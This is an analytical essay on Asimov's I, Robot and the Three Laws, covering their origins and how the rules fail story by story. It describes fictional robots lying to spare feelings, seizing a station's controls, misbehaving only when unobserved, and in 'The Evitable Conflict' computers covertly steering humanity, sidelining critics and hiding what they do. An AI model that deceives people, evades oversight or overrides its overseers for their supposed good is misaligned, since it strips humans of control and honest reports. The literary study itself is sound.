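# Asimov's I, Robot and the Three Laws of Robotics: how the rules fail and what that shows

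## The book, the text of the laws and where they came from

The Three Laws of Robotics are ranked rules that the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) wrote for his fictional robots. He first stated them in full in "Runaround", a 1942 magazine story, and they bind the robots in *I, Robot*, a collection of nine stories that Gnome Press published in 1950. In most of those stories, a robot built to obey the laws does something nobody intended. That is why writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, still bring up the laws when someone proposes to control a machine with a list of rules.

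The book presents the laws as an extract from an imaginary "Handbook of Robotics, 56th Edition, 2058 A.D.":

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must follow the orders that people give it, unless "such orders would conflict with the First Law".
3. It must keep itself from being destroyed, provided that this "does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

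The exceptions in the Second and Third Laws establish the order of priority. A robot must refuse an order to hurt someone, because obeying would break the First Law, but it must obey an order to walk into danger, because obedience outranks survival. It may protect itself from damage, though not by injuring the person causing it. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a study written for computer professionals, concludes from this ranking that a robot apparently has to take itself apart if a human being orders it to.

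The second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, requires much more of a robot than the first half. A robot that only has to avoid injuring people can obey by standing still. If it must also prevent harm, it has a reason to interfere whenever people do something risky. Asimov said he added the clause because of "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough with the lines "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive".

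Taken literally, the wording means that a higher law always overrides a lower one, even when much less is at stake under the higher one. The stories apply this ranking less strictly. In "Runaround" an engineer explains that each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a push towards or away from an act, and the plot depends on two of these pushes balancing.

### Nine stories and an interview

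The stories first appeared in magazines, and Asimov later wrote a frame story to connect them. In 2057 a young reporter interviews Susan Calvin, who is seventy-five and about to retire from U.S. Robot and Mechanical Men, the company that builds the robots. Calvin is a "robopsychologist", who works out why robots behave as they do. She prefers robots to people and tells the reporter that they are "a cleaner, better breed than we are". The stories are her recollections, some of them second-hand. Four feature Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, who test new models in the field and usually run into trouble with them.

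All these robots have a positronic brain, a globe of platinum-iridium sponge about the size of a human brain. The laws are part of its basic design. Asimov wrote in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) that the production and destruction of positrons marks out the paths in the sponge, but that he had no idea how.

The book follows the fictional history of robots, so its order differs from the order in which the stories came out.

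| Order in the book | First publication |
|---|---|
| "Robbie" | September 1940, as "Strange Playfellow" |
| "Runaround" | March 1942 |
| "Reason" | April 1941 |
| "Catch That Rabbit" | February 1944 |
| "Liar!" | May 1941 |
| "Little Lost Robot" | March 1947 |
| "Escape!" | August 1945, as "Paradoxical Escape" |
| "Evidence" | September 1946 |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | June 1950 |

### Adam Link and Robbie

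Robots in the magazines of the 1930s often turned on their makers. "I, Robot", by Eando Binder (the joint pen name of the brothers Earl and Otto Binder), was an exception. Published in *Amazing Stories* in January 1939, it is the written confession of a robot called Adam Link. A falling object kills the scientist who built Link, the housekeeper assumes the robot committed murder, and armed men come to hunt it down. The robot finds a copy of *Frankenstein* that its maker had kept from it, and begins to understand why people are afraid. It decides that a fair hearing is not worth several deaths, and prepares to switch itself off.

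Asimov was nineteen and admired the story. On 3 May 1939 he met the Binders at a meeting of the Queens Science Fiction Society in New York, and by the usual account he began a sympathetic robot story of his own, "Robbie", three days later. Asimov's question-and-answer essay on robotics (1980) also dates the writing to May, but in *The Complete Robot* he gives 10 June as the day he started. He took the story to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, who turned it down as too close to Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", a recent story about a robot that falls in love with its creator. Frederik Pohl, a friend of Asimov's who was editing *Super Science Stories* on almost no money, printed it in September 1940 under the title "Strange Playfellow", which Asimov disliked for the rest of his life.

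"Robbie" takes place in 1998. Robbie, a robot that cannot speak, is nursemaid to eight-year-old Gloria Weston. Gloria's mother wants the robot out of the house. She says it has no soul, "and no one knows what it may be thinking", and that some small part could come loose and send it berserk. The neighbours keep their children away, and New York has just banned robots from its streets at night. Her husband answers that the First Law makes harm "a mathematical impossibility", but he then gives in, and the Westons replace Robbie with a collie. Gloria pines for Robbie. Eventually her father arranges a family tour of the robot factory, where he has secretly had Robbie put to work. Gloria sees Robbie and runs straight into the path of a tractor. Robbie reaches her in time when none of the adults can.

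Robbie never malfunctions. The trouble comes from people's fear, which eventually prevails. Calvin tells the reporter that between 2003 and 2007 most governments banned robots on Earth for everything except research. Clarke points out that when Robbie rescues Gloria, it snatches her up at full speed and knocks the breath out of her, so it must have judged a small hurt better than a fatal one. An absolute ban on injury would not have worked here, because even in the gentlest story in the book the robot has to compare harms.

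### Campbell's part

On 23 December 1940 Asimov visited Campbell again. According to Kirkus Reviews, he brought an idea for a story about a telepathic robot, and as they discussed it, Campbell listed the rules such a machine would have to follow: it could not hurt people, it had to obey orders, and it had to protect itself.

For decades Asimov credited Campbell with inventing the laws, while Campbell said that they were already in Asimov's stories and that Asimov had not bothered to isolate them. Asimov later found some support for Campbell's view in his early work. In "Robbie" the father says that the robot "just can't help being faithful and loving and kind", and in "Reason" a character says that robots are "guaranteed to be subordinate". These lines contain the ideas of safety and obedience but do not address what happens when the two conflict, which is what makes the laws interesting.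 A mutual friend, the writer Randall Garrett, suggested that the laws came out of a symbiosis between the two men, and Asimov happily accepted the suggestion. He had dedicated *I, Robot* to Campbell, "who godfathered the robots".

The laws appeared in print in stages. "Liar!" (May 1941), the story of the telepathic robot, has a single "fundamental law", "On no conditions is a human being to be injured in any way", not even if another human being orders it. This version already puts safety above obedience, but it has no inaction clause and no rule about self-preservation. In "Runaround", which Asimov wrote in October 1941, Powell lists all three laws. The story also contains what Asimov believed to be the first printed use of the word "robotics", which he had assumed already existed, like "physics". Three laws of robot behaviour had already appeared in William P. McGivern's "Sidney, the Screwloose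 Robot" (*Fantastic Adventures*, June 1941), in which Sidney's laws are to be industrious, efficient and useful.

Asimov added the laws to "Robbie" and "Reason" for the 1950 book. Mr Weston's confident speech about the First Law is one of these additions; the magazine version had only the line about the robot being made faithful. The additions fit "Reason" less well, since its robot protects people it does not believe are real. Together with the move of "Runaround" to second place, they make it seem that Asimov had the whole system in mind from the start.

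### The 1950 book and its title

Martin Greenberg, who ran Gnome Press, met Asimov at the end of December 1949 and signed him two days later, according to a fan history that j d worthington quotes. Asimov wanted to call the collection *Mind and Iron*. The phrase still appears in the introduction, where Calvin mocks the reporter's idea of a robot: "Mind and iron! Human-made! If necessary, human-destroyed!"

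Greenberg chose *I, Robot* instead. Asimov objected that Binder had a well-known story of that name, but Greenberg dismissed this. Pohl, by then Asimov's agent, remembered it differently. He said that the manuscript had no title when he handed it over, that he put Binder's on the contract as a stopgap, and that nobody changed it. Both accounts could be true if Greenberg took credit for a title he had found on the contract. Asimov came to like the title. Mental Floss quotes his autobiography, in which he called it "far better than mine" and thought it had probably helped sales.

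Gnome Press printed 5,000 hardback copies, priced at $2.50. Asimov gave the publication date as 2 December 1950, which may be a little early, since the copyright registration is dated 20 December and the first known newspaper notice appeared on 7 January 1951. The book did not sell well at first, according to EBSCO. Asimov said that Greenberg never paid him any royalties.

### What Asimov thought of the laws

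In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist makes a living being that destroys him. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which gave English the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and wipe out humanity. Asimov complained in his essays that by the 1930s the magazines were printing this plot over and over. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex", the belief that artificial beings will turn on their makers, and he gave it to characters such as Mrs Weston so that the stories could show it was mistaken.

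Asimov thought it mistaken because people who build dangerous things also build in protection. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, and a robot would be one more manufactured object. "The safety may not be perfect (what is?)", he wrote, but it would be as complete as people could make it. In *The Complete Robot*, he described arriving at a robot that was "neither Menace nor Pathos", an industrial product designed by matter-of-fact engineers. In the 1980 essay, which Inside Science quotes, he said that his robots were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it".

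In 1981 Asimov argued that the laws were obvious because they were implicit in the design of almost every tool. A tool must be safe to use. It must do its job, unless doing the job would harm the user. It must stay in one piece, unless its use or someone's safety requires its destruction. When people asked him whether engineers would one day govern real robots by the Three Laws, he said yes, and called them "the only way" for rational people to deal with robots, or with anything else. He added, sadly, that human beings are not always rational. He freely admitted that none of this rested on technical knowledge, since he had never worked with robots or computers. As a scientist, he was embarrassed that people might remember him for "the non-existent basis of a non-existent science".

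All this fits poorly with the later habit of reading *I, Robot* as a warning against rules. Part of the explanation is that laws that always worked would have given Asimov no plots, and he recalled his relief at finding "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to keep new ones coming. Clarke describes the laws as primarily a literary device, although he also treats the stories as a thought experiment about whether rules could reliably control a partly independent machine. A failure invented for the sake of a plot is poor evidence that rules fail in practice, but it can still expose a real difficulty. Asimov's own comparison with tools contains one. A hilt protects a hand without having to recognise a hand or decide what counts as a cut, whereas the First Law protects people only as well as the robot can judge who is human and what would harm them. Asimov would presumably have replied that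 engineers find and correct such faults, as Powell and Donovan do in his stories.

The first reviewers treated the book as entertainment. *The New York Times* called it "an exciting science thriller", suitable for readers not already unnerved by the atomic age. Groff Conklin, in *Galaxy Science Fiction*, found it "continuously fascinating". P. Schuyler Miller recommended it in *Astounding* for its humour, warm characters and "puzzle situations".

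## Laws in conflict, a weakened law and the limits of judging by conduct

When "Runaround" begins, Powell and Donovan have been on Mercury for twelve hours and are in danger of roasting. The photocell banks that keep the sun's heat out of their station are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. The nearest selenium pool is seventeen miles away, and their suits protect them for only about twenty minutes in direct sunlight, so Donovan has sent Speedy, a fast new robot designed for Mercury. Five hours later, Speedy has not come back. Donovan's tracking shows that it has circled the pool four times in two hours. When the men get close enough to call to it, it recites scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

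In *Runaround*, Powell works out the cause while he and Donovan shelter in the shadow of a cliff. Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so the company has strengthened its Third Law. Donovan gave his order in passing and without urgency, so the Second Law pushes only weakly. Volcanic gas containing carbon monoxide is seeping out near the pool, which nobody had foreseen. Carbon monoxide attacks iron, and a robot is mostly iron. The closer Speedy gets to the pool, the harder the Third Law pushes it back, until at a certain distance the two potentials cancel out. The deadlock also disorders half of Speedy's brain, which is why it sings.

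Speedy thinks the men are playing games, so they cannot just repeat the order more firmly. Donovan proposes increasing the danger instead. The station has plenty of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated, so they have two old robots throw jars of it behind Speedy. Speedy runs from the new gas towards the men, but as the gas drifts off, the robot slows, turns and goes back to its circle. Powell sees that they can "only change the position of balance".

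With only the First Law left to try, Powell walks out into the sun, too far to get back unaided, and calls for help. The old robot he rode out on, whose designers had forbidden it to move without a rider, starts towards him riderless and ignores his order to stop. Speedy hesitates, recites one more line, then recovers and carries him into the shade. Donovan later sends Speedy for selenium again "at all cost", this time to a different pool, and it returns in forty-two minutes. Because the pool is different, the story doesn't show whether urgency alone would have been enough at the first one.

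The story does not explain why the First Law did not drive Speedy to the pool, even though the men will die without selenium and the inaction clause forbids a robot to let that happen. Presumably Speedy did not know they were in danger. Donovan treated the errand as routine, and a robot can act only on harm it is aware of. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which turns science fiction plots into test questions about robot behaviour, omits this detail. In its version, the robot describes the selenium as "crucial to the humans' survival" and still feels torn between the Second and Third Laws. The possible answers include retreating for good, forcing a way through the danger and examining its own programming. Asimov's robot would not have had this choice, because knowing that the men's lives depended on the selenium would have brought in the First Law.

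### The circle in numbers

Asimov gives no figures, so the following model is only an illustration, and not his. Let *d* be the robot's distance from the pool, in arbitrary units. The order pulls the robot towards the pool with a strength of 4, wherever it is. The danger pushes it away with a strength of 10 − *d*, which is 10 at the pool itself and falls to nothing at a distance of 10. The robot settles where the two are equal:

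10 − *d* = 4, so *d* = 6.

At a distance of 7 the push is only 3, weaker than the pull of the order, so the robot moves in. At 5 the push is 5, and the robot moves out. It therefore drifts back to 6 from either side. Because both forces depend only on distance, nothing holds it at one point on the circle, and it can go round indefinitely.

| Situation | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | Where the robot ends up |
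|---|---|---|---|
| Casual order | 4 | 10 − *d* | Distance 6 |
| Casual order, more gas | 4 | 14 − *d* | Distance 10 |
| Urgent order, original danger | 12 | 10 − *d* | At the pool |
| Strict priority | Any strength | Any strength | At the pool |

The extra gas moves the circle outwards from 6 to 10, and when the gas clears, the robot returns to 6, as Speedy does. An urgent order of strength 12 outweighs the original danger even at the pool, where the push is greatest. With the extra gas, though, the same order would leave the robot stuck at a distance of 2.

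The last row describes strict priority, the literal reading of the printed laws, in which a higher law always wins. A robot built this way would have gone to the pool at once on Donovan's casual order, since the Third Law would have counted only where the Second did not apply. Powell explains that an order normally sets up a higher potential than the danger does, so in everyday use weighing the laws gives the same result as ranking them, but only while the two potentials stay far enough apart. The company had strengthened Speedy's Third Law, and Donovan's casual order gave the Second Law less weight than usual, which closed the gap. The fault in "Runaround" therefore lies in how Speedy's brain weighs the laws, which the text only ranks.

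A strict ranking of the laws might not have served the men better. Speedy is limping by the time they return with the acid, and if the gas had disabled it at the pool, they would have had neither selenium nor a robot. The company also had a sensible reason for strengthening the Third Law, because under a strict ranking any idle remark could send a very costly machine to its destruction.

Ranking the laws doesn't help when the First Law conflicts with itself. In "Evidence", Calvin imagines a robot that finds a madman about to set fire to a house with people in it. She thinks the robot would do its best to stop him without killing him, but if it had to kill him, the conflict might well drive it mad. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses a similar case involving a hitman and a victim, and proposes giving the machine a numerical value for each possible outcome. The machine uses these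 values and the likelihood of each outcome to calculate the best action, and flips a coin if two actions are equally good.

That is also a form of weighing, but it would probably have kept Speedy from circling. Speedy responds to whichever push is stronger where it is standing. A robot that compared whole outcomes would have chosen either to fetch the selenium at some risk or to stay away in safety, and then done it. Running around for hours beside a corrosive gas and bringing nothing back is worse than either. The hard part would then be setting the values, because somebody at the company would still have had to decide how much the safety of a robot as expensive as a battleship should count against a casual request.

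### Half of the First Law

The trouble in "Little Lost Robot" starts with a deliberate change to the law. At Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids, physicists developing a faster-than-light drive sometimes have to work briefly in weak gamma radiation. The exposure doesn't harm them, but ordinary robots keep rushing in to pull them out. In a weak field the robot succeeds and work stops, while a slightly stronger field destroys the robot's brain before it reaches the man. When the staff point out that a person can safely stay there for half an hour, the robots reply that the person might forget and stay for an hour. Orders to keep away fail because the First Law outranks the Second.

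The inaction clause sets no threshold for how likely or how serious a harm must be before a robot has to act. The government could have asked for one, but instead it has the company secretly build a few robots without the clause. Their First Law forbids only harming a human being.

Calvin learns of this when one of them, Nestor 10, goes missing, and she is appalled. Her colleague Peter Bogert, a mathematician, insists that the company has modified the law, not removed it, and that the new robots have given no trouble for nine months. Calvin replies that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Letting go would not break the law, because at that moment the robot could still prevent any injury. Once the weight was falling, gravity would be doing the harm, and the robot would be free to change its mind and do nothing. The ban on injury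 therefore depends on the duty to prevent harm, which the company removed.

Gerald Black, an overworked young physicist, lost his temper with Nestor 10, swore at it and told it to "go lose yourself". It obeyed by hiding on a cargo ship among sixty-two unmodified robots that look identical to it. All sixty-three now deny having worked at the base. Calvin wants to destroy them all, but Bogert and the general in charge refuse because each robot costs thirty thousand dollars, so she has to find a test that will identify Nestor 10.

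In Calvin's first attempt, a weight falls towards a seated man and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. An ordinary robot has to leap forward to save him, but Nestor 10 can choose, so she hopes it will react late or not at all. All sixty-three robots leap, ten times in a row. For the second attempt, she tells the robots that deadly electric cables lie between them and the man. The ordinary robots should still try to save him, even if it destroys them. Nestor 10 has no duty to save anyone and no order to move, so self-preservation is the highest law that applies to it and it should stay put, but all sixty-three robots do the same.

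When she questions the robots, they explain that one of them, they cannot say which, had pointed out that a robot that died on the way would save nobody and could not help anyone later. The argument is a good one, and it changes their behavior remarkably, since robots at the base had been running into lethal gamma fields for much the same purpose. These sixty-two still have the complete First Law, but another robot has persuaded them that it requires something different.

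Calvin uses Nestor 10's own argument to expose it. She separates the robots, has Bogert warn each of them that deadly gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger, and sits in the chair as that person. The beam is harmless infrared. Ordinary robots of this model can detect radiation but cannot tell one type from another, so they stay where they are. Nestor 10 has learned physics from the base's technicians and recognises the infrared. It jumps because it expects the others to recognise it and jump too, and remembers a fraction of a second too late that they cannot identify infrared. When Calvin calls it over, it tries to attack her, muttering that no one must find it, and Black kills it with a burst of real gamma rays.

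The main fault here is the altered law, and Black's figure of speech triggered the failure. However, the ending does not quite prove Calvin right. The robot never uses the dropped-weight loophole, and its attack would violate even the shortened law, which Calvin thinks was still partly restraining it. She attributes the attack to robots' resentment of taking orders from beings they consider inferior, which she thinks half a First Law restrains less well than a whole one. This is a claim about the psychology of Asimov's robots, and the story contains only one case of it. The loophole is a matter of logic and would exist even in a machine that felt no resentment.

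*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes much of *I, Robot* as a study of what happens when people change the strength or order of the rules. That fits Speedy's strengthened Third Law and Calvin's cable test, where removing the inaction clause puts self-preservation first. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *laws of robotics*, Roger MacBride Allen's authorised sequels, which began with *Caliban* in 1993, include a faction of "New Law" robots that also lack the inaction clause.

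### Two breakdowns with other causes

In "Escape!", a rival company's computer has wrecked itself trying to design an interstellar engine, and the rival offers U.S. Robots the same problem. Calvin suspects that the solution involves human deaths, so a machine pressed to answer would face a dilemma like the one that destroys the robot in "Liar!". Before giving the data to the Brain, a giant computer with a child's personality, she tells it not to worry about death, because "we don't mind". She only wants it to hand back the page that causes trouble. Instead, the Brain builds a ship and launches it with Powell and Donovan on board, and the two men die during the jump and come back to life on the other side. Calvin's remark had reduced the weight the Brain gave to death just enough for it to look at the equation again and see that the death was temporary. Even so, the strain turns it into a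 practical joker, and it stocks the ship with nothing but beans and milk. The problem lies partly in the law's wording, since "harm" does not specify whether a temporary death counts. The outcome also depended on how much weight the Brain gave the First Law, and here reducing that weight produced the useful answer. It is still unsettling that a casual reassurance can weaken the highest law without the speaker noticing.

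In "Catch That Rabbit", the fault lies in a robot's limited capacity, not in the laws. Dave, a mining robot that directs six subsidiary robots as if they were its fingers, passes every laboratory test and works perfectly while anyone is watching. Left alone, it sometimes stops digging and leads the six in marches and dances, which it cannot remember afterwards. Donovan and Powell bring down part of a tunnel roof to trigger the fault, and trap themselves. Powell then notices that the trouble always comes in emergencies, when Dave has to command all six at once, and he shoots one of the subsidiaries. With only five to direct, Dave has enough capacity to recover and dig the men out. Dave needed less initiative when people were nearby, so their presence stopped the fault and ordinary inspection could never reveal it.

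### What good conduct can prove

Dave performed perfectly under observation, but its testers learned very little from this. Two other stories are also about how much anyone can learn about a robot's mind from its behavior.

The robot in "Reason" is QT-1, or Cutie, which Powell and Donovan have assembled to run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. Cutie does not believe that they made it. It is sure only that it thinks and therefore exists, and it reasons that no being can make another superior to itself. Humans are soft and need sleep, so Cutie concludes that they cannot have made it. It decides that its creator must be the energy converter, which everything on the station serves, and calls it the Master. It wins the other robots over to this belief and bars the men from the control room.

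No evidence changes Cutie's mind. When the men build a robot in front of it, Cutie answers that they have only assembled parts the Master made. It has read the station's books, and believes the Master provided them for simple minds that need an explanation. Powell concludes that "you can prove anything you want by coldly logical reason" if you choose the right starting assumptions. Then an electron storm strikes. If the beam wanders even slightly, it will burn hundreds of square miles of Earth, and the men wait outside in despair. Cutie holds the beam steady to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond of arc, better than they could have done. It thinks it has only kept the dials where the Master wants them.

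Powell decides that the laws explain everything. Keeping the beam steady protects people, whether Cutie knows it or not. Cutie considers itself the better operator, so the First Law requires it to keep the men away from the controls, even though this means disobeying them. Powell dismisses Cutie's belief in the Master with "what's the difference what he believes!" He even suggests sending new robots to the station to learn the religion before they take over other stations.

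This reading is more comforting than the evidence allows. Cutie denies that Earth exists, so it cannot be protecting Earth's people on purpose, and Powell has to assume that the First Law works in it below the level of belief. A simpler explanation is that Cutie wants the dials in balance, and balanced dials happen to be good for Earth. Both explanations predict exactly what it did in the storm. They would predict different behavior if an instrument gave a false reading, or if people on Earth urgently needed the beam switched off. A robot unknowingly guided by the First Law might then do the right thing, while one that served only the dials would carry on, and Cutie has already stopped taking orders. The problem in this story is Cutie's beliefs about the world, not the wording or weighting of the laws, and those beliefs do no damage because the job happens not to depend on them.

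In "Evidence," Stephen Byerley's conduct is known, but people dispute whether he is human. Byerley, a district attorney, is running for mayor. His opponent, Francis Quinn, claims that he is a robot because nobody has ever seen him eat or sleep. Calvin offers Byerley an apple and he eats it, but she says this proves nothing, since anyone who built such a convincing robot would have made it able to eat. An X-ray would settle the matter, but Byerley asserts his right to privacy and wears a device that blocks X-rays.

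That leaves his behaviour as evidence. Calvin explains that if Byerley breaks one of the Three Laws, he is not a robot. If he keeps them all, he may be a robot or "may simply be a very good man", because decent people also protect others, defer to proper authority and look after themselves. Quinn objects that she can never prove his case, and she agrees. She is right, because conduct can help decide between two explanations only where they predict different conduct, and a law-abiding robot and a kind man would act alike over most of a prosecutor's life. The laws are working properly here, but they resemble ordinary morality too closely to serve as a test for robots.

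One part of the test still seems to work, since a robot could not hit a man. At a public speech a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, Byerley knocks him down, and Calvin tells a reporter that Byerley is human. Later, in private, she tells Byerley that a robot may strike a "man" who is really another robot. Quinn had claimed that Byerley's reclusive teacher was the real Byerley and had built the robot. By the time of this conversation, Calvin knows that the teacher spent the three months before the election in the country, and her colleague Alfred Lanning had estimated that a humanoid robot would take two months to make. So even an apparent breach of the First Law proves nothing unless the observer knows whether the victim was human.

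Calvin caught Nestor 10 because she designed the test and kept its real purpose from the robots. In "Evidence", the suspect, Byerley, designs the test himself. He admits that his own men spread the story that he was unable to hit anyone, so that somebody would be sure to challenge him. Years later, Calvin tells the reporter that she believes he was a robot, but nobody will ever be able to check because he had his body atomised when he died.

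## How the meaning of harm widens from hurt feelings to humanity

In the stories about Robbie, Speedy and Nestor 10, the First Law applies to physical dangers: a tractor, the heat of the sun and a falling weight. But the law doesn't define "harm", and some of Asimov's robots interpret the word much more broadly. In "Liar!" it includes hurt feelings. In "The Evitable Conflict" it means harm to humanity as a whole, and in a later novel a robot lets a man poison the Earth for humanity's sake.

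### The robot that told people what they wanted to hear

In Asimov's "Liar!", a robot called RB-34, or Herbie, comes off the assembly line able to read minds. Making a positronic brain takes 75,234 operations, and nobody knows which of them caused the ability. Alfred Lanning, the company's director of research, keeps the discovery secret while he, Susan Calvin, Peter Bogert and a young technician named Milton Ashe look for the cause.

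Herbie finds scientific textbooks too simple to be interesting. It prefers romantic novels because human emotions puzzle it. It soon learns that Calvin, who is thirty-eight, is secretly in love with Ashe. It tells her that Ashe loves her too, and that the pretty girl who once visited him at the plant was only his cousin. Calvin starts wearing make-up. When Bogert shows Herbie his calculations, it finds no mistake in them and calls him the better mathematician. It also tells him that Lanning has already resigned and that Bogert will be the next director. Herbie also supports Lanning, whose mathematics contradicts Bogert's.

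The lies soon collapse. Ashe tells Calvin that he is about to marry the girl. Bogert, sure of his promotion, defies Lanning, who suspends him. Calvin stumbles back to Herbie, which tries to persuade her that she is dreaming and that Ashe loves her in the real world. Then Bogert and Lanning arrive and demand to know whether Lanning has resigned. Herbie says nothing, because either answer would hurt one of them.

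Calvin is the first to understand, and she asks the men what kind of harm the First Law forbids. Bogert answers, "any kind". A robot that can detect disappointment and wounded pride must count them as injuries, so it will give everyone the answer they hope for. Clarke draws the same conclusion about any robot that is aware of human feelings, and quotes a later Asimov story in which rejecting a friendly gesture "would do injury". Ordinary robots avoid the problem only because they cannot tell what people feel.

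Calvin then turns the First Law against Herbie, the robot that knows what went wrong in its own assembly. Lanning and Bogert want the answer, but getting it from a machine would humiliate them. Telling them would therefore hurt them, but so would keeping quiet, and the law also forbids harm through inaction. Calvin repeats the two halves of the dilemma until Herbie screams and collapses, incurably insane. She admits that she did it deliberately, and the company loses its best chance of explaining the error.

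The wider meaning of harm explains why Herbie cared about Calvin's feelings, but it doesn't fully explain the lies. Herbie could read Ashe's mind, so it could have known about the wedding and foreseen that false hope would make the news worse. A robot that considered her feelings over the following month would have told her the truth gently or declined to discuss Ashe. Herbie behaves more like Speedy at the selenium pool, responding to the strongest push at that moment, which is Calvin's immediate disappointment. Its later breakdown happens because it cannot choose the smaller of two hurts. Robbie made that choice when it knocked the breath out of Gloria to save her life, and a robot with the same ability would have found Calvin's question awkward but harmless.

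### The Machines' small mistakes

"The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052. Four large regions have replaced the world's nations, and Stephen Byerley, the politician from "Evidence", is World Co-ordinator. Each region has a Machine, a giant computer that plans its economy. The Machines cannot enforce their instructions, but people follow them because war, unemployment and famine have disappeared. Nobody can check the Machines' working, because mathematicians designed one positronic brain, used it to help design a more complicated one, and reached the Machines after ten such steps.

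Lately there have been small errors. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen from about 0.001 per cent of output to just under 0.1 per cent. The regional vice-co-ordinator, Ching Hso-lin, puts this down to the growing complexity of the yeast industry that feeds his people. Byerley tours the four regions and finds the other officials just as relaxed.

| What went wrong | Who was involved | What happened to them |
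|---|---|---|
| An iodine plant failed when a more efficient one opened in the same city | Rama Vrasayana, who ran the plant | He took a lesser job at the new plant |
| A cave-in helped to put the Mexican Canal two months behind | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge | He refused a demotion and quit |
| Output fell at the Almaden mercury mines in Spain | Consolidated Cinnabar, a Northern company | It began selling out to a Spanish group |
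| World Steel produced too much | Five of its directors | Calvin says they are losing their grip on the industry |

Byerley notices that all these cases involve members of the Society for Humanity, which claims that the Machines are destroying human initiative. Its members include powerful industrialists who resent taking orders from a computer.

Vincent Silver, who now directs research at U.S. Robots, says that the Machines correct their own errors. Hiram Mackenzie, the Northern vice-co-ordinator, says that nobody can feed them false data, because a Machine rejects any figure that does not fit the rest of its data. It would not plan Iowa's farming around an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit, for example. If the Machines are sound and their data is correct, someone must be ignoring their answers. Byerley concludes that the Society for Humanity is sabotaging the economy to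 destroy public faith in the Machines. He wants to outlaw it and make every future executive swear not to belong to it, even if that restricts some civil liberties.

Calvin tells Byerley that banning the Society for Humanity will fail, because the Machines can no more be wrong about disobedience than about steel production. When an executive ignores an instruction, the Machine includes that disobedience in the data for its next answer. It can then bias the answer just enough that the executive, by disobeying, produces the result the Machine intended. If the Society's members are losing money and influence, the Machines must intend them to.

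She explains why by extending the First Law. Because the Machines work for all humanity, the law now forbids them to harm humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the destruction of the Machines would be its most likely cause. They must therefore protect themselves first, which they do by easing their opponents out of positions of power. Self-preservation is still the lowest of the Three Laws, but the Machines put it first because the extended First Law requires it.

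Calvin calls this "a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots". Byerley's theory also predicts that the Society's members will do badly, since people who ignore good advice usually do. Two details fit Calvin's theory better. Villafranca insists that he followed the Machine faithfully and that it first gave a different answer. He may be making excuses, as his superior assumes. But the Machine also permitted the new plant without warning Vrasayana, and disobedience by him would not explain that.

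When Byerley asked one of the Machines about the steel, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin points out that it did not say there was no explanation. She thinks it is keeping quiet because people would be unhappy, and their pride would suffer, if they knew that the Machines were directing their future. Herbie lied for the same reason, and his lies humiliated Calvin, but she does not object this time. The Machines' idea of harm now covers humanity as a whole but still includes hurt feelings, which gives them a reason to conceal everything else they do.

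### Good government or the end of human control

Byerley's response is "How horrible!" Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!", because there need never be another war.

Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, reads her answer as close to Asimov's own. Reger dates the story to the years just after the United Nations was founded and sees in it the beginnings of Asimov's belief in political unity and in systems that make people cooperate, even against their inclinations. In a 1987 editorial that Reger quotes, Asimov wrote that somebody was going to govern him, either "a distant bureaucrat, or the neighborhood bully", and that he would choose the bureaucrat.

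Much in the story supports this reading. The Machines do as little harm as they can. Vrasayana still has a job, his workers easily found others, and in exchange the world has peace and enough to eat. Calvin also denies that people ever controlled their future. She says they were always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces they did not understand.

Byerley objects to this in the story, even though Calvin believes he is a robot. He says that if Calvin is right, the Society is right too, and humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that the Machines might decide people would be happier with less technology and a smaller population, or in a rigid caste society, and would then take them there, preferably without telling them. The critic David Langford made a similar complaint about *Robots and Empire*, the 1985 novel in which Asimov returned to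 the idea. In a 1987 review for *White Dwarf*, he wrote that the robots' new law amounted to the end justifying the means, and that Asimov "doesn't even seem mildly worried by the implications".

Calvin's comparison of the Machines to the climate is the weak point in her argument, because people can overcome natural conditions. In the Tropic Region they have watered deserts and wiped out the tsetse fly. On Calvin's account they could never overrule the Machines in the same way, since the Machines would anticipate the attempt and make it fail. She may be right that life under the Machines is better. But she also says that only the Machines know what humanity's ultimate good is, so nobody can check whether life will stay better.

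The story hints at another drawback. Europe is peaceful and sleepy, its population is falling, and it has produced nothing new in half a century. Its vice-co-ordinator, Madame Szegeczowska, compares it to Greece under Roman rule, which she calls "a sort of death, but it was restful". But the Tropic Region also has a Machine and is full of building and ambition, so the Machines cannot be the whole explanation for Europe's stagnation.

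### Daneel, Giskard and the Zeroth Law

By the time of *Robots and Empire*, people have settled fifty "Spacer" worlds, where they live for centuries with robots to serve them. Reger describes the Spacers as complacent in their abundance and wary of Earth, whose people have begun to settle new planets. Two of the main characters are robots. R. Daneel Olivaw looks human, and R. Giskard Reventlov can secretly read and alter minds. They discover that the Spacer roboticist Kelden Amadiro and his assistant, Levular Mandamus, plan to make the Earth's crust radioactive. The First Law prevents the robots from attacking either man.

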